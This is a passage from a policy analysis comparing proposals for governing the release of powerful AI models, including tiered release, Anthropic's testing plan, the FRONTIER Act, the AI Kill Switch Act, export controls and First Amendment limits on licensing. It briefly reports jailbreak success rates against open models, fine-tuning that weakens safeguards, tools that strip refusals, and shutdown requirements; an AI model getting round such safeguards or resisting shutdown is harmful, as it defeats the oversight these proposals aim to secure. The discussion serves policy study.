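Suppose that in March somebody uses an altered copy to help make a biological weapon, and more than 50 people die. Once the company has good reason to believe that its model materially contributed, it must report this to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, to California within 15 days, and to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission could then order the company to withdraw the model, but the copies would keep working. The Commission would have had a better chance of preventing the harm by demanding documents, testing the model and restricting its release between the company's notification and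 15 January.

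## Proposed rules for deciding releases

Current law lets an American developer publish a powerful model's weights without any official having examined the model. Some people would make open release depend on a safety assessment, others would let a public body block a release, and others would leave open models alone. Each proposal must specify what triggers the rule, what evidence counts, who decides, how long the decision takes, whether anyone can appeal and what happens to open weights. Many of these questions overlap with the seven-part test for departures, but a law would also bind developers who would never explain themselves voluntarily.

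### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations begins its proposal, *Beyond the Binary*, by noting that companies have no common standard for releasing models. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A company can also neglect its own standard, as Meta did when it published its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its safety framework.

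The centre proposes that developers release a model's weights openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced enough. Other advanced models would stay closed or be available only to a limited group of users. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would assess models and define the thresholds, and governments would enforce them. The centre wants to act before there is proof of harm. It notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but that so few people are checking that a model could cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed.

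The evidence these rules require is hard to gather. According to research the centre cites, users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often miss the change. An assessment therefore has to cover the modified versions other people will make, as OpenAI tried to do when it tested gpt-oss. Few small developers could afford such testing.

The main drawback of tiered release is delay, which also reduces access somewhat. A developer can open a closed model later if new evidence supports it, but can't undo an open release, so an assessor who is unsure should start with the more restrictive tier.

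### Mandatory testing with a power to block

Anthropic's more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports and the strongest models would publish a review.

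A government agency could then act on four grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue instead of acting alone, and that developers should be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. It offers these as options that lawmakers can combine.

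This plan works well for hosted models, because a developer can still restrict one after a bad review. It works less well for open weights. The developer has to publish its test results when it releases a model, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The agency could punish a company for publishing dangerous weights, and the threat of losing its next launch might deter it, but copies of the weights would remain. In July Anthropic called for testing before release and argued that tests should determine whether open models are riskier. Testing would solve this problem only if developers also had to wait for the result before releasing the weights.

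Since June, Anthropic has both narrowed and widened its proposal. In October it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it. Under this procedure, Commerce could not have shut off Fable 5 just by sending a letter.

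The word "imminent" makes the draft much weaker than the June plan, because an evaluator might be confident that a model will help criminals within a year but unable to say that an attack is close. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

Amodei went further on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block both training and release when a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't kept up. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

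OpenAI also published a federal plan in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

Anthropic's approach gives up some speed, and its thresholds would exclude a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense.

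### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes that developers get the exemption from competition law they have asked for only if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations.

The schedule matters because American open releases are currently occasional, so nobody can plan around the next one. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The institute also considers Chinese models less safe. In a 2025 government test, common jailbreaks got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model, which suggests that open-weight models needn't be so easy to turn against their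 users.

A suitable model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone copying the developer's best work. The institute thinks such models exist but admits the range is narrow. It may be narrowest in programming, since a model that writes excellent code is usually good at finding flaws in it.

Because the exchange is voluntary, a developer that doesn't want the exemption could keep everything closed, or publish a dangerous model without any evaluation. The exemption would also reduce public accountability somewhat, because competition law is one of the few checks on a handful of companies agreeing among themselves what to release.

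### Leaving open models alone

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses the Mythos Preview episode to argue against restriction. It argues that Anthropic controlled access to one model but not to the ability, because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same code with older, freely available models. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported matching Mythos and Fable by coordinating several models. The institute wants voluntary federal guidelines, better tools for validating models and more research, and sees "no feasible way to shut down open-source development".

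The evidence is stronger for finding flaws than for building attacks. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend in building attacks. The evidence also covers only software. Voluntary guidelines would not stop a developer from ignoring them and publishing a model that could help people make a pandemic virus.

The Cato Institute considers government restriction a greater danger than open models, because officials who favour one kind of model could interfere with people's access to information. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and closed models, drop export controls that don't work and focus more on the firms that provide access to models.

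These positions preserve access and speed but give up accountability, since nobody outside the developer could stop a release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, takes a position between these and a ban. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks.

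### Bills before Congress

Bullock prefers the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text on Trahan's website, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as part of the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

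The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which is slightly looser than the term suggests but still requires more than a plausible danger. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill doesn't require the government to go to a judge first.

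The bill also needs people to run it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the work one new office would have to do, including licensing verifiers, reading every incident report, reviewing the thresholds, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. An office with too few staff would probably approve weak verifiers or take too long to notice a problem.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version of the July bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. It would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, risk reports and incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*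 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), a bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and a company selling access to it had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, these conditions exclude a model in its first months and almost any model that its developer gives away. The Act also excludes incidents during structured tests, such as the Hugging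 Face break-in that preceded the bill by days.

Other bills go further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act, which would have the national standards institute lead model testing and would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That prohibition could apply to people who publish tools for removing models' refusals. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, defines deploying a system to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", according to the copy on congress.wiki, so its drafters intended it to cover open weights.

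None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and the Kill Switch Act is in committee too. No AI safety bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without a comprehensive federal law. Any bill that hasn't passed Congress by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto the bills they pass.

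The table leaves out the bills that are still outlines.

| | Tiered release | Anthropic's June plan | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Manhattan Institute | R Street and Cato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Wish to publish an advanced model | Computing power plus revenue or spending | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the largest developers | Use of the antitrust exemption | None |
| Evidence | Risk assessment showing safety | Company tests and an outside review | Verifier's continuing assessment | Independent risk evaluation | The developer's own, under voluntary guidelines |
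| Who decides | Expert bodies set thresholds; governments enforce | An agency, perhaps through a court | Commerce Secretary | The developer, after the evaluation | The developer |
| Time and appeal | Weights stay closed until the evidence is good enough | Fast court review suggested | Verifier has 72 hours to report | Predictable schedule | No wait |
| Open weights | Allowed once shown to be safe | Same tests as closed models | An order helps only before publication | Required, if safe | Unrestricted |
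| Mainly gives up | Speed | Speed, and coverage of small developers | Adaptability, if the office is too small | Some competition law | Accountability |

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on when the ban takes effect.

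Before a model's weights are published, a government can fairly easily enforce a ban on releasing them at home. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, officials know who they are, and the weights are still on the companies' own machines. But the government has little power over a developer abroad.

After a model's files are published, a government can still make the model harder to find and use. If the United States banned it, Hugging Face, an American company, would have to take the files down, and American cloud providers would have to stop hosting them. Law-abiding businesses would switch to other models. But people could still exchange copies directly. The published files of Kimi K3, for example, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that anyone can host the leading Chinese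 models anywhere in the world.

The ban would therefore most affect people who weren't going to misuse the model. It would cause an attacker some trouble, because a model this large needs a rack of expensive chips, which an attacker who can't buy them has to rent. A cloud provider required to check what its customers run might notice. That check would miss smaller models that run on a single machine.

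A Lawfare essay mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that sanctions were "on the table". Both measures would put the burden on hosts, which a government can find, rather than on individual users. They would also reduce the competition among hosts that keeps prices down and protects customers from being cut off.

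### Where export controls could still bite

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. American rules have largely not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that even the Biden-era control on model weights, which the Commerce Department removed in November, excluded models with public weights.

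Controls could still affect unpublished weights, since a licence requirement would apply to the developer before copies spread. Just Security warns that extending the requirement to open models would mean checking every recipient, which would destroy open access. It would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Chips are a better chokepoint because they are physical objects and the most advanced come from very few factories. Restricting them slows the training of new models and limits how many copies of a model a user can run, though it doesn't remove existing models from anyone's computer. Amodei wants to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China and to end remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want the annual defence bill to include a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. Leaders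 of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions, so these may become law before any of the bills on testing.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration also looked ready to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to them. This could make it harder for a Chinese developer to build its next model, but it wouldn't stop people in the United States from using the models it has already released.

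Controls on hosted access have the strongest effect, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, but they work only on closed models. A government that relies on them would make its own country's closed models less dependable than foreign open ones. Mayer Brown warns that if the Commerce Department can regulate remote access under its existing powers, it could also regulate a wide range of activity that export controls have never covered.

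### What free speech would demand of a licence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which means stopping someone from publishing before a court has found the publication unlawful. If a model's weights count as speech, a rule requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedent concerns encryption. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and was refused. A district court held that his source code was speech because people could read the language it was written in. Weights are different, since nobody can read them to learn what the developer meant. Another essay on Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expression and so have a claim to the strongest protection for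 speech. On that view, the government would have to show that its rule was a narrow way of meeting a compelling need.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Bartholdi, 2026) relies on two other doctrines. It argues that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. If courts accepted the second argument, companies could challenge not only a ban on publication but also a government order to add a safeguard.

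*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for approving films. The censor must prove that a film is unprotected, any ban before a court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation, and the court must decide promptly. A licensing scheme also needs clear standards so that officials can't refuse licences arbitrarily.

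Commerce's June letter would have failed this test, because it gave no details of the danger and no judge reviewed it in advance. Anthropic's October draft comes closest to passing, since it requires the government to persuade a judge. Tiered release is the hardest to reconcile with the test in the United States, because it requires the developer to show that a model is safe, whereas the 1965 rule requires the government to show that it isn't. An American version could require the developer to submit its tests and wait for a short, fixed period, during which the government would have to go to court or let the release proceed.

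A short wait makes particular sense for open weights. Releasing them before the court rules could make its decision pointless, while a few weeks' delay means the developer loses some sales and the public loses some access. The wait would be harder to justify for a hosted model, because a judge can restrict it later.

### One model under three proposals

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in AI revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. The model builds working attacks on up-to-date web browsers more reliably than any free model. In biology, it gives a novice little more help than a search engine does.

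Under tiered release, the hacking result determines the outcome. The company keeps the weights private but can offer the model through its own service, with filters on hacking requests and an unfiltered version for verified defenders. Because the biology risk is modest, the company doesn't need to block most biology questions, which Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

Under Anthropic's June plan, the developer tests the model, publishes the results and can release the weights the same day. The evaluator then considers the model as deployed, with no filters or monitoring, and probably finds a significant risk. The agency can seek a fine and stop the developer's next launch, but it can't recover the weights. Under the October draft, the agency might not be able to take even those steps. A single attack can cause more than $1 billion in damage, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017, but the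 government would struggle to show that one was imminent.

Under the Manhattan Institute's exchange, the evaluator would probably reject the full model. The company could then publish a weaker version on schedule and keep its antitrust protection, or give up the protection and publish the full model, which the exchange doesn't forbid.

| | Tiered release | Anthropic's June plan | Manhattan Institute |
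|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights at launch | No | Yes, with penalties afterwards | Only if the company gives up the exemption |
| Hosted model with filters | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator accepts the safeguards | Yes |
| Full weights once free models are equally good at hacking | Probably | Same risk of penalties | Probably |

The last row differs because the assessors under tiered release and the exchange could take marginal risk into account. Anthropic's test is whether the model poses a significant risk, even if a free model already poses the same one. A developer might then face penalties for publishing something that attackers already have. But Anthropic's test is better at preventing a series of small steps, each only slightly riskier than the last open model, from reaching a dangerous level.

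If the model were strong in biology and modest at hacking, the wait under tiered release should be much longer. Software companies can prepare for a new hacking tool in months, while vaccines and stockpiles take years. A rival's release of an equally capable model would make the company's weights less important, but it would leave people just as unprepared for a pandemic.
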